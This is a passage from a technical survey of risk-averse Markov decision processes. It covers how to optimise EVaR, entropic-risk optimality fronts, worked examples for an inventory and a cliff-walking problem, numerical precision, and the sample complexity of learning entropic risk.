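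The example also shows a drawback of using EVaR that the paper does not discuss. Minimising EVaR selects the sure payment, which has a CVaR of 1, even though the gamble has a CVaR of only $0.02 \times 3/0.5 = 0.12$. EVaR equals CVaR for the payment because the payment is certain, but for the gamble it exceeds CVaR by enough to reverse the ranking.

To be certain of coming close to the global minimum, Hau and colleagues use a grid. Let $\Delta$ be the range of the total cost and $\delta$ the error that the operator will accept. The grid starts at $\beta_1 = 8\delta/\Delta^2$ and continues with

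$$\frac{1}{\beta_{k+1}} = \frac{1}{\beta_k} - \frac{\delta}{\log(1/\alpha)},$$

until $\beta_K$ is at least $\log(1/\alpha)/\delta$. The operator runs the entropic recursion once for each grid value and keeps the policy with the lowest $h$.

The spacing makes $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ fall by exactly $\delta$ from one grid value to the next. Entropic risk never falls as $\beta$ rises, so between two neighbouring grid values, $h$ is at most $\delta$ below its value at the left one. At the last grid value, $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ is at most $\delta$, so a larger $\beta$ lowers $h$ by at most $\delta$. By Hoeffding's lemma, the entropic risk at the first grid value, $\beta_1$, exceeds the mean by at most $\beta_1\Delta^2/8 = \delta$, so a smaller $\beta$ also lowers $h$ by at most $\delta$. For a finite horizon, the chosen policy's EVaR is therefore within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable.

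Since $1/\beta$ falls in equal steps, the number of runs is easy to count:

$$K = \Bigl\lceil\frac{\Delta^2\,\log(1/\alpha)}{8\,\delta^2}\Bigr\rceil.$$

For the pump, whose costs range from 0 to 10, keeping the error to at most 1 takes 38 runs, and keeping it to at most 0.1 takes 3,745. About half of the grid values lie between $\beta_1$ and $2\beta_1$, where $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ changes fastest.

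With discounting and an infinite horizon, each run multiplies $\beta$ by the discount factor at every step and ends with the ordinary expected-cost table. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the paper's theorem gives a total time of order $S^2A\,(\log(1/\delta)/\delta)^2$ at a fixed discount factor. One of the two logarithms comes from a loose estimate of $K$ and disappears when $K$ is counted exactly. The theorem also states an error of at most $\delta$, but its proof gives $2\delta$, with one $\delta$ from the grid and one from cutting off the horizon. Running the algorithm with $\delta/2$ reduces the bound to $\delta$ without changing the order of the running time.

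In the paper's experiments, the algorithm typically had to solve 20 to 50 entropic problems. A run that starts at $\beta$ also computes tables for $\beta\gamma$, $\beta\gamma^2$ and so on, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Hau and colleagues suggest reusing these tables in later runs to reduce computation, which would add a small error.

### Total cost without discounting

If the process runs until it reaches a terminal state, its total cost may have no upper limit. The range $\Delta$ is then infinite, and Hoeffding's lemma gives no starting value for the grid. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* replaces the lemma with a direct test. The algorithm starts with a guess $\beta_0$ and halves it until the lowest entropic risk at $\beta_0$ is within $\delta$ of the lowest expected cost. (The paper's theorem states this condition as an inequality that no $\beta_0$ can satisfy,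 but its algorithm states it correctly.) The rest of the grid follows as before, and a linear program solves the entropic problem at each value.

As with entropic risk, the MDP has to be transient. Some stationary deterministic policy is then optimal for EVaR, so the operator doesn't need to know the current time step, although she would with discounting.

EVaR is finite whenever entropic risk is finite at some positive $\beta$, because the search skips any $\beta$ where entropic risk is infinite. For example, the process in the table that stops with probability 0.5 after each step has infinite entropic risk from $\beta \approx 0.693$ upward, but its EVaR of 8.82 is attained at $\beta \approx 0.57$.

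### A criterion with no recursion of its own

This seems to contradict the theorems on Bellman recursions. EVaR is coherent and law invariant, and among measures with both properties only expected cost and the worst case are time-consistent. EVaR therefore can't have a recursion that applies it to each state's remaining cost. The attempt to carry the risk level $\alpha$ as an extra state also failed, even for a fixed policy.

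The earlier example, where a fair coin decides whether the operator has to choose between a gamble on 0 or 2 and a payment of 1.5, resolves the contradiction. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the EVaRs are:

| Judged from | Gamble | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| The decision state | 1.79 | 1.50 |

A recursion that minimised EVaR in the decision state would pay, and so discard the better plan. The outer search instead finds the best $\beta$ at the start, which is 0.86, and never compares EVaRs in the decision state. At that $\beta$, the gamble has an entropic risk of 1.39 in the decision state, which is below 1.5, so the entropic recursion keeps the gamble.

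The theorems therefore rule out a recursion on EVaR itself, but they do not rule out a search over criteria that each have a recursion. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR similarly searches over a target $w$ and solves a dynamic program for each target. In both methods, the outer parameter contains the information about other branches that a single state lacks. The CVaR method also needs a budget in the state because the excess over a target depends on past cost, whereas past cost factors out of the exponential used for EVaR.

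EVaR has the same drawback as CVaR. The chosen $\beta$ is specific to the starting state, and an operator who replans in the decision state with $\alpha = 0.7$ will pay instead of gambling. To carry out the plan whose EVaR she computed, she has to keep using $\beta$ (with its discount, if any) and ignore $\alpha$. This is easier than tracking a budget, because $\beta$ doesn't depend on what has happened.

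Nested EVaR removes the inconsistency by applying EVaR at every step, but it is a different criterion from static EVaR. Hau and colleagues note that earlier work on EVaR in MDPs mostly optimised the nested version. For the plant with two valves at $\alpha = 0.1$, the static CVaR is 10, the static EVaR is 64 and the nested EVaR is 100. Since one-step EVaR is never below one-step CVaR, the corrected tail bound for nested CVaR also holds for nested EVaR, but is looser.

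### Finitely many policies for every β

A fine grid repeats a lot of work, because neighbouring values of $\beta$ usually have the same optimal policy. For the pump, 3,745 runs would find only three policies. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* uses the term "optimality front" for the list of optimal policies and the intervals of $\beta$ on which each is optimal.

The front is finite for a finite horizon. An MDP has finitely many deterministic Markov policies, and the expected exponential of each is a finite sum of terms $p\,e^{\beta c}$. Two different sums can be equal at only finitely many values of $\beta$, so the best policy can change only finitely often. The paper also proves that in an MDP with randomly drawn costs and probabilities, each change almost surely affects the action in only one state at one time. For the pump, only the action in the worn state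 changes at $\beta \approx 0.088$, and only the action at the start changes at 0.418.

To find the values of $\beta$ at which the policy changes, the paper's algorithm moves along the range of $\beta$ in steps that cannot skip a change. Suppose that in some state the second-best action has an entropic risk higher than the best by a gap $A$, and that the remaining cost has a range of $D$. Multiplying the gap by $\beta$ gives a difference between two logarithms of expected exponentials. The slope of this difference in $\beta$ is a difference between two expected costs, so it lies between $-D$ and $D$. The difference therefore stays positive, and the best action stays the same, for every $\beta'$ with

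$$|\beta' - \beta| < \frac{\beta A}{D}.$$

The paper states this for step costs between $-1$ and $1$, where $D$ is twice the number of time steps left. The guaranteed step in $\beta$ can be much shorter than the distance to the nearest change in the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, servicing the pump is better than skipping service by only 0.012, so with $D = 10$ the guaranteed step is about 0.0006, although the nearest change is 0.08 away. When the guaranteed steps become too short, the algorithm uses a fixed minimum step, which can make it miss a policy that is optimal only on a very narrow interval.

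The algorithm works backwards through the process and splits the range of $\beta$ further at each stage. For each state and interval of $\beta$, it stores the distribution of the remaining cost, so the operator gets the exact distribution of the total cost for every policy on the front.

She can use the front to minimise EVaR without a grid. For a fixed policy, the level that defines EVaR is a convex function of $1/\beta$, so a one-dimensional search on each interval finds its lowest value. But if she mainly cares about CVaR, she can do better by computing the true CVaR of each policy on the front and choosing the policy with the lowest. The EVaR-optimal policy is on the front, so the chosen policy's CVaR is no higher than the EVaR-optimal policy's CVaR, and therefore no higher than the lowest EVaR. She can use the same front for every $\alpha$, and for VaR and threshold probability.

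In the example with a sure payment of 1 and a gamble on a cost of 3, both actions are on the front. The sure payment has a CVaR of 1 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0.12, so comparing CVaRs selects the gamble, which the EVaR criterion rejected. For the pump at $\alpha = 0.05$, comparing VaRs selects the policy that runs the worn pump, which has a VaR of 0, over the EVaR-optimal policy, which has a VaR of 0.2.

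However, choosing by the true measure can't recover a policy missing from the front. In the previous section, policy B was half as likely as policy A to reach the catastrophic level, but A has the lower entropic risk at every positive $\beta$, so B never appears on the front. Policies that react to past cost are also missing, including the plan that lowers the probability of catastrophe to 0.375 in the example with three rounds. In that example, the front for $\beta > 0$ contains only the policy of paying in every round, which makes the catastrophe certain.

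## How the resulting policies perform in computed examples

Using only entropic policies gives up some safety compared with tracking past cost. In a small model, an operator can compute both kinds of policy and measure the loss, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* does for an inventory problem. At the lowest threshold, its best entropic policy is about nine times less likely than the risk-neutral policy to end with a very poor total, but 20 times more likely than the history-dependent optimum. All the examples in this section measure profit or reward, so the dangerous tail is the lower one, and a higher VaR, CVaR or EVaR is better.

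### Ten steps of running a store

A store can hold 10 units of a single good and starts empty. In each of ten steps, it pays 1 per unit already in stock, can order more at a fixed cost of 3 plus 2 per unit, and sells at 4 per unit. Ten customers arrive per step, and each wants one unit with probability 0.5. The optimality front for this problem contains 20 policies.

The thresholds are fractions of the highest achievable mean profit. Out of a million runs, the expected number that end at or below each threshold is:

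| Policy | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 | 39,100 | 87,800 |
| Lowest Chernoff bound | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 | 39,100 | 87,800 |
| Risk-neutral | 111 | 424 | 5,730 | 46,200 | 97,700 |
| Nested threshold probability | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| History-dependent optimum | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 | 16,500 | 44,700 |

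The first two rows differ only in how the operator picks a policy from the front. Picking the one with the lowest Chernoff bound nearly doubles failures at the lowest threshold compared with picking by the true probability. At the higher thresholds, the two choices perform equally well or nearly so.

The nested objective's policy does far worse than the risk-neutral one. It fails 14 times as often at the lowest threshold, and it always fails at thresholds of half the mean or higher, as a store that never ordered anything would. This is weak evidence against nested measures in general, because threshold probability is a strange measure to nest. Taken literally, the recursion adds a probability from the next step to an amount of money from the current step, then compares the sum with a threshold in money.

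### What the true probabilities leave out

The table gives the true probabilities under the model, not the Chernoff bounds. It therefore shows that using the bound to choose policies yields good ones, but not how much an operator could prove from the bound alone.

A simpler rule than those in the paper illustrates how loose the Chernoff bound can be. If the store restocks to five units in every step, it earns about 51 on average, and the exact probability of earning 13 or less, about a quarter of that mean, is 0.00038. The best Chernoff bound on this probability is 0.0032, roughly eight times as high. If the bound were equally loose for the best policy on the front, it would be about 100 in a million. That is close to the risk-neutral policy's true probability of 111 in a million, so the bound would show almost none of the improvement.

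The experiment also assumes that the operator knows the demand distribution exactly. If each customer wants a unit with probability 0.45 instead of the assumed 0.5, the restocking rule's probability of earning 13 or less rises to about 0.0076, 20 times as high. This 10 per cent error in mean demand matters as much here as the gap between the front and the history-dependent optimum.

### When past profit matters

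The store earns an uncertain amount in every step, so two runs can reach the same step with the same stock and very different profits. Suppose the threshold is 13 and little stock is left. A store that has already earned 20 can stop ordering and finish safely, while one that has earned 5 has to keep trading. A Markov policy must place the same order in both cases.

As the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75 of the mean, the optimum's advantage over the front falls from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, but the absolute difference grows from 12 runs in a million to about 43,000. Whether tracking past profit is worth the larger table therefore depends on how much harm a failure does.

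The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that the optimum is significantly better than any Markov policy can achieve, because the front contains only Markov policies that minimise some entropic risk. Another Markov policy might lie between the front and the optimum. The table does not show how much of the loss comes from ignoring past profit and how much comes from using entropic risk.

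In the paper's second environment, Cliff, the gap disappears. A walker has 15 steps to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff along one edge, and each move has a probability of 0.1 of going in a random direction. Falling gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the goal at step $h$ gives $1 - h/30$. The best policy on the front falls with probability 0.0372 and fails to reach the goal with probability 0.0465, and both figures equal the history-dependent optimum. The risk-neutral policy's figures are 0.0450 and 0.0484. (For the policy with the lowest Chernoff bound, the paper prints a probability of falling of 0.0338. This must be an error, since it is below the optimum.)

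Remembering past reward does not help here because the walker earns nothing until the run is effectively over, so her past reward is zero at every decision. The ordinary Bellman recursion could also directly minimise the probability of falling. The Cliff example therefore confirms that the front contains good policies, but an operator would not need the front to solve it.

### Smaller differences in VaR and CVaR

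For the store, the same policies differ much less when judged by VaR and CVaR:

| Policy | VaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | VaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 37 | 40 | 32.54 | 35.56 |
| Highest EVaR | 36 | 40 | 32.28 | 35.46 |
| Risk-neutral | 36 | 40 | 31.45 | 34.68 |
| Nested risk measure | 35 | 38 | 30.00 | 33.80 |

(The paper divides profit by 40 when it defines the reward, but these values fit the undivided profit. Restocking to six units in every step, for example, earns about 52 on average.)

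At $\alpha = 0.05$, choosing from the front raises the CVaR by about 3 per cent over the risk-neutral policy. This improvement looks small next to the ninefold one above because CVaR averages over the worst 50,000 runs in a million, and a change that affects only the worst hundred barely changes that average. An operator who tunes her policy to a 5 per cent tail may therefore miss most of the possible improvement against much rarer losses. The nested measure again comes last, although at $\alpha = 0.5$ its CVaR of 44.89 is slightly better than the risk-neutral 44.74. The paper gives no history-dependent optimum for VaR or CVaR, so we don't know how far these policies are from it.

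In Cliff, maximising EVaR can give a worse CVaR than ignoring risk. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the policy with the highest EVaR has a CVaR of −0.08, compared with 0.08 for the risk-neutral policy and 0.11 for the best policy on the front. The nested policy has a CVaR of −0.5 at every level up to $\alpha = 0.5$, so it falls in at least half of all runs. A coding error or an unlucky way of breaking ties seems a more likely explanation than excessive caution, since at $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary can at most double each probability.

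### EVaR in five discounted problems

Hau and colleagues tested their EVaR algorithm on five problems from earlier work:

- an operator decides when to repair a machine;
- a gambler starts with 7, wins each bet with probability 0.7 and tries to reach 10;
- a store can hold up to 100 units;
- a smaller store can hold up to 40 units and faces a mean demand of 30;
- a swimmer can struggle upstream for a larger reward.

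The discount factor is 0.95 for the gambler and 0.9 elsewhere. For each policy they simulated 100,000 runs, of 200 steps for the gambler and 100 steps for the others. All risk levels correspond to $\alpha = 0.1$ here. The policies had the following CVaRs:

| Method | Machine | Gambler | Large store | Small store | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | −4.56 | 5.47 | 52.3 | 193 | 379 |
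| EVaR algorithm | −4.62 | 7.87 | 76.6 | 195 | 382 |
| EVaR algorithm with β fixed over time | −10.00 | 7.41 | 73.1 | 194 | 217 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.5$ | −4.58 | 7.64 | 56.0 | 182 | 217 |
| Nested CVaR | −10.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 135 | 217 |
| Risk level as extra state | −4.83 | 8.27 | 55.1 | 82 | 101 |

In two of the five problems, the gambler and the large store, the EVaR policy raises the CVaR by about 45 per cent compared with the risk-neutral policy. It also lowers the mean, from 17.1 to 14.3 for the gambler and from 128 to 114 for the large store. In the other three problems, the risk-neutral policy is within about 1.5 per cent of the EVaR policy. For the machine, the risk-neutral policy even has the better EVaR, −6.53 against −6.73, which is possible because the algorithm has an error tolerance of 2.

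Nested CVaR can produce a policy so cautious that it does worse than the risk-neutral policy even when comparing bad runs. In the machine example, its mean, VaR, CVaR and EVaR are all −10, so it is practically certain to lose 10, while the risk-neutral policy loses an average of only 4.56 in its worst tenth of runs. In the large store example, the nested policy earns nothing, which again suggests that it never orders.

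Keeping β fixed while discounting gives the same results as the nested policy, −10 for the machine and 217 for the swimmer, so in these two problems the resulting policy is just as cautious. Using $\beta = 0.5$ for both problems also works well for the machine but badly for the swimmer, because the swimmer's rewards run into the hundreds, and on that scale the risk measure with $\beta = 0.5$ is close to the worst case.

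The last row gives results for the recursion of Chow and colleagues, which Hau and colleagues later proved unreliable. The EVaR algorithm beats it in four problems, but this does not show that the algorithm comes close to the best possible CVaR, because the experiment includes no exact method that tracks past reward. If the simulated values are accurate, the EVaR policy is not optimal for CVaR in the gambler's problem, since the flawed recursion found a policy with a CVaR of 8.27, compared with 7.87 for the EVaR policy.

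The published settings for the swimmer set the range of the total reward to 10, but the mean and the CVaR of the chosen policy differ by 491, so the algorithm's error guarantee does not apply. The simulated values do not depend on this guarantee, but they describe only the worst tenth of outcomes. An event with a probability of one in a million would most likely not occur in 100,000 runs.

### A gambler who quits too early

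*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* solves another gambling problem, this one without discounting. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 to 7, each equally likely, and wins each bet with probability 0.68. She may quit at any time and keep her capital. The game also ends if she reaches 7 or goes broke, and going broke counts as −1.

The paper computes the EVaR-optimal policy at four risk levels. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the gambler always quits at once. At $\alpha = 0.4$ she bets one unit at a time as long as she has more than 1, so she ends with either 1 or 7. At $\alpha = 0.7$ and $0.9$ she also risks going broke. The paper simulates 7,000 games for each policy and compares them with no other risk-averse method. However, the gambler's-ruin formula gives exact values for the first two policies, and for a third that bets one unit every time until she has 7 or nothing:

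| Policy | Mean | EVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | EVaR, $\alpha = 0.4$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 4.00 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 1.93 |
| Bet one unit, stop at 1 | 5.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 3.09 |
| Bet one unit, never stop early | 6.03 | −0.25 | 2.13 | 1.36 | 4.56 |

Among these three policies, choosing by EVaR gives the same selections as the paper's algorithm. Under CVaR, the third policy is best at both levels by a wide margin. The paper recommends EVaR partly because it closely approximates CVaR at the same level, but in its own example the approximation is too loose to rank the policies as CVaR does.

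The third policy has a 12 per cent chance of ending in ruin. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the CVaR adversary can multiply this probability by at most 5, to 61 per cent, while the EVaR adversary can raise it to 91 per cent.

If catastrophe means going broke, quitting at once and stopping at 1 are still the right policies, because their probability of ruin is zero. But if any final capital of 1 or less is catastrophic, never stopping early is the safest of the three. It fails with probability 0.122, compared with 0.143 for quitting at once and 0.26 for stopping at 1.

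## What exact computation and learning cost

A finite-horizon entropic recursion takes as many arithmetic operations as the one for expected cost, which is the usual reason for calling it tractable. This count assumes exact arithmetic and known transition probabilities. Rounding causes little trouble in practice, although exact comparisons can be hard. Learning the probabilities from data is a bigger problem, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially in β times the largest total cost.

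### Overflow and rounding

The recursion for $W_t(s)$ stores expected exponentials of cost. Double-precision arithmetic, the standard on most computers, cannot represent numbers above about $e^{709}$. If an analyst enters the pump's costs in dollars and leaves β at 0.5, a failure costs 10,000 and the program must compute $e^{5000}$, which overflows to infinity. Storing $V$ instead of $W$ does not help if the program still evaluates the exponential before taking the logarithm.

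The remedy is called log-sum-exp. Let $x_i$ be β times the cost of moving to next state $i$ and continuing from there, and let $m$ be the largest $x_i$. Then

$$\log \sum_i p_i\,e^{x_i} = m + \log \sum_i p_i\,e^{x_i - m}.$$

No exponent on the right is positive, so nothing overflows. The state with $x_i = m$ contributes $p_i$, so the sum does not round to zero. For the worn pump this gives $(5000 + \log 0.1)/0.5 \approx 9{,}995$ dollars, and one more step gives the 9,991 dollars found earlier.

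Very small values of β cause the opposite problem. At $\beta = 10^{-15}$, with costs in the original units, the expected exponential for running the worn pump is about $1 + 10^{-16}$. Double precision rounds this to 1, and the program reports a risk of 0 instead of 0.1. Most numerical libraries have functions for $e^x - 1$ and $\log(1+x)$ that avoid this rounding error.

Rounding errors grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Entropic risk is monotone, and adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to the risk, so an error of at most $\eta$ in the next states' values changes the current value by at most $\eta$. If every step adds a new rounding error of at most $\eta$, the error after $T$ steps is at most $T\eta$. Rounding may make a program choose the worse of two nearly tied actions, but the resulting policy is within $2T\eta$ of the optimum.

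### Why an exact comparison can be hard

If two actions have different entropic risks, computing enough digits of each will show which is lower. If the risks are equal, no finite number of digits can prove it, so an exact algorithm needs another way to recognise a tie.

At $\beta = 0.5$, choosing between skipping the pump's service and paying for it (with replacement if the pump is worn) means comparing $0.9 + 0.1\,e^{0.75}$ with $e^{0.1}$. Both exponents are multiples of 1/20, so with $\tau = e^{1/20}$ this becomes a comparison of two polynomials, $0.9 + 0.1\,\tau^{15}$ and $\tau^2$. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses the same reduction. When the data are rational, the exponential function enters only through one number, $e^{1/D}$ for some whole number $D$. This number is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. Two polynomials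 with rational coefficients can therefore agree at $\tau$ only if they are identical, which a program can check directly. If they are not identical, computing both values to enough digits shows which is larger.

The number of digits needed depends on how close to zero a polynomial can come at $\tau$ without being zero. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2025), in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, call a lower bound on this distance a root barrier. Given a root barrier, a program can determine the polynomial's sign by computing its value to slightly better accuracy than the barrier.

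### Entropic risk in stochastic games

*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) studies the exact problem in a more general setting, where an opponent chooses the action in some states. Rewards are nonnegative and accumulate without discounting or a fixed end. The problem is to decide whether the player can guarantee an entropic value of at least a given threshold. Both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and depend only on the current state, so only finitely many strategies need to be compared.

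The difficulty comes from the numbers. Even if a fair coin decides between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, and the exponential has base 2 and a risk factor of 1, the entropic value is $2 - \log_2 3$, which is irrational. The complexity depends on the base and on how the input is written:

| Input | Games | MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| General, including base $e$ | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | same |
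| Base and all other numbers rational | polynomial space | polynomial space |
| Also whole-number rewards, with rewards, risk factor and threshold in unary | NP ∩ coNP | polynomial time |

Schanuel's conjecture is an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti removed the need for it when the base is $e$, the risk factor is a fixed algebraic number and the other data are rational. Their algorithm takes exponential time.

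Polynomial space means that memory grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, although the running time may grow exponentially. NP ∩ coNP means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. Unary notation writes 1,000 as a thousand strokes, so the polynomial-time result allows the running time to grow with the size of the rewards, not just with their number of digits. A reward of 1,000 has ten binary digits and a reward of $2^{1000}$ has only 1,001, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the input when rewards are written in binary.

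Baier and colleagues cite a proof that the corresponding problem for threshold probability is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial space. The problem for entropic risk with rational inputs can be solved in polynomial space, but the paper leaves open whether a faster method exists.

An MDP can be solved approximately in time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of correct digits, and the product of the risk factor and the largest reward. The running time also depends on the smallest nonzero reward. Over a finite horizon, using log-sum-exp makes the running time depend mildly on large rewards, because larger numbers only require more digits.

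These results do not carry over directly to costs. With nonnegative rewards, each step multiplies the exponential by a factor of at most 1. The paper treats this factor as a probability of continuing, which turns the problem into one of reaching particular states. Positive costs give factors above 1, which cannot be probabilities. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) allows such factors as long as they are rational. If the process is certain to reach an absorbing state, the computation takes only polynomial time.

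Without that guarantee, even deciding whether the expected product is finite is at least as hard as comparing two integers written as products of powers, such as $3^{1000}$ and $2^{1585}$. Comparing logarithms settles this case quickly, since $1000\log_2 3 \approx 1584.96$. But the proofs that a polynomial number of digits of the logarithms always suffices each assume one of two unproved conjectures in number theory.

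An operator who only wants a good policy or a valid certificate can avoid these problems. A near-tie barely affects the policy's value, and rounding every table entry upwards keeps the certificate valid.

### A disaster missing from the sample

The transition probabilities are harder to estimate. In the earlier example from Thoppe and colleagues, a risky action earns 1 per step but may lead to a state that costs 10 per step for ever. If the probability of this transition is 0.01, the action's fixed-β value is a cost of 47.6. A learner who has tried the action 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of never having seen the transition. In that case, her estimated model omits it, and she values the action at a gain of 10.

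If the probability is only one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 trials misses the transition equally often. This hardly matters for expected cost. The true value is a gain of 9.9, the estimate is a gain of 10, and the risky action is the right choice under both. But the true fixed-β value is a cost of 9.5, so missing the transition makes the estimate wrong by almost 20 and leads the learner to choose the wrong action.

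A similar example gives a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs. Suppose the total cost lies between 0 and $H$. In one model it is always 0, and in the other it is $H$ with probability $e^{-\beta H}$ and 0 otherwise. The second model has an expected exponential of almost 2, so its entropic risk is about $0.69/\beta$, compared with 0 for the first. A learner who observes far fewer than $e^{\beta H}$ trajectories will almost certainly see only zeros in either model, so no method can then estimate the entropic risk to within $0.3/\beta$ in both. The required number of trajectories is on the order of 22,000 for $\beta H = 10$ and 485 million for $\beta H = 20$.

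The exponent therefore depends on the largest total cost, which can be much smaller than the number of steps. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) proves a lower bound of this kind for learning a policy over a finite horizon. As β tends to 0, this bound becomes the standard one for expected reward.

Averaging $e^{\beta C}$ over simulated runs is inefficient even when the sample contains the costly trajectories. For the 100 small risks at $\beta = 1.65$, the variance of $e^{\beta C}$ is about three million times the square of its mean, so estimating the Chernoff bound with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 300 million simulated trajectories. Estimating the true probability of a total of 5 or more to the same relative accuracy, by counting how often it happens, takes about 29,000. An operator who can simulate a fixed policy should therefore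 estimate the probability of catastrophe by counting, and use the backward recursion to compute the mean of $e^{\beta C}$ without sampling.

### Upper and lower bounds on the number of samples

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* studies a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action she chooses. The criterion is the recursion that discounts but keeps β fixed. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the recursion for the estimated model.

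Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. To estimate all optimal values to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability, the algorithm needs at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2}\,e^{2|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$$

samples. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least

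$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\beta^2}\,e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is also the largest possible discounted total here, so it corresponds to $H$ in the example above. For expected reward, the number of samples grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. Finding a good policy has the same lower bound as estimating the values, and its upper bound is larger by a factor of at most $\min(S, 1/(1-\gamma)^2)$.

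At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the exponential factor was about 490 million in the upper bound and 22,000 in the lower bound. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and reduced the exponent in the upper bound to $|\beta|/(1-\gamma)$. The remaining gap between the bounds is polynomial in the effective horizon.

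Estimating a single expectation shows why such an improvement is plausible. Let $X = e^{\beta C}$ lie between 1 and $M$. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, requires about $M^2$ samples to estimate $E[X]$ to a fixed relative accuracy. But $E[X^2]$ is at most $M\,E[X]$, so the variance is at most $M$ times the squared mean. An inequality that uses the variance therefore requires only about $M$ samples.

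Bahrami and colleagues describe these results as following work by Fei and co-authors from 2020 and 2021, in which the learner has no such simulator. That learner acts in episodes of fixed length and is judged by its regret, the total loss compared with following the best policy from the first episode.

These bounds all describe the worst case. In the process with 100 small risks, a learner who knows that every step has the same chance of a cost needs to estimate only one probability. After she observes 100,000 steps, her estimate of the entropic risk at $\beta = 1.65$ has a standard error of about 0.08. If she assumed nothing about the distribution of the total cost, which can reach 100, the general argument would require about $e^{165}$ trajectories.

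### Convergence rates and their constants

A learner can also update its value estimates after each observed transition without building a model. The fixed-β recursion takes the logarithm of an expectation, and the logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of that quantity. Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this bias. One keeps a separate, faster-moving estimate of the expectation and takes its logarithm. The other works directly with the exponentials, where a single sample gives an unbiased estimate.

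Naskar and colleagues prove that the error of both algorithms shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates, up to logarithmic factors. This is the usual rate for averages of random samples, but the constant in front of it can be enormous. For the algorithm that works with exponentials, the proof relies on each update reducing the relative error, before sampling noise, by at least a factor $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$. If all estimates start at 1, the paper's definition gives approximately

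$$1 - \gamma_{\text{eff}} \approx e^{-2\theta R/(1-\gamma)}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-2\theta R/\gamma}\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the largest reward or cost of a step and $\theta$ is $\gamma$ times the risk parameter β.

In the example with the risky action, $\theta = 0.1$, $R = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so $1 - \gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. When the algorithm updates every state and action at once, the theorem requires step sizes of $a/(n+1)$ with $a$ above roughly 270 million, so the guarantee is of no practical use in this two-state problem.

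The algorithms can still work well. In the paper's experiment, a walker crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff, where each step costs 1 and a fall costs 30. After 500 episodes at $\theta = 10$, both algorithms preferred routes away from the cliff, while a risk-neutral learner preferred the shortest route beside it. For these settings $1 - \gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is about $e^{-6000}$, so the theorem does not explain the result. The slippery cells made falls common enough to appear in training, so the experiment does not show how the algorithms handle a disaster absent from the training data.

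### Certificates from an estimated model

A Chernoff certificate computed from estimated probabilities applies only to the estimated model. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated probability of failure is 0, and the certificate approaches 0 as β grows, whatever the true probability is. The operator has to run the recursion with a confidence limit on the probabilities instead of the estimates.

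In the 100-step process, suppose that the operator knows the steps are independent and identical but has to estimate the chance of a cost. In each row below she has seen costs in exactly 1 per cent of the steps, and a total of 5 is catastrophic:

| Steps observed | 95% upper limit on the chance per step | Certificate for $P(C \ge 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0118 | 0.031 |
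| 1,000,000 | 0.0102 | 0.017 |

Using the estimate of 0.01 directly would give 0.016 in all three cases. The confidence statement applies to the model rather than to a particular β, so the operator can still search over β without a further correction. If she estimated $E[e^{\beta C}]$ separately for each β from sampled trajectories, she would have to correct for the search.

In a larger MDP, the limits must hold for all states and actions simultaneously. The operator can then solve a robust MDP, in which an adversary chooses the worst probabilities within the limits in each state. Optimising a quantile over the plausible models would target 95 per cent confidence more directly, but Benyamine and colleagues describe that problem as NP-hard, and their theorem on law-invariant measures rules out dynamic programming for it.

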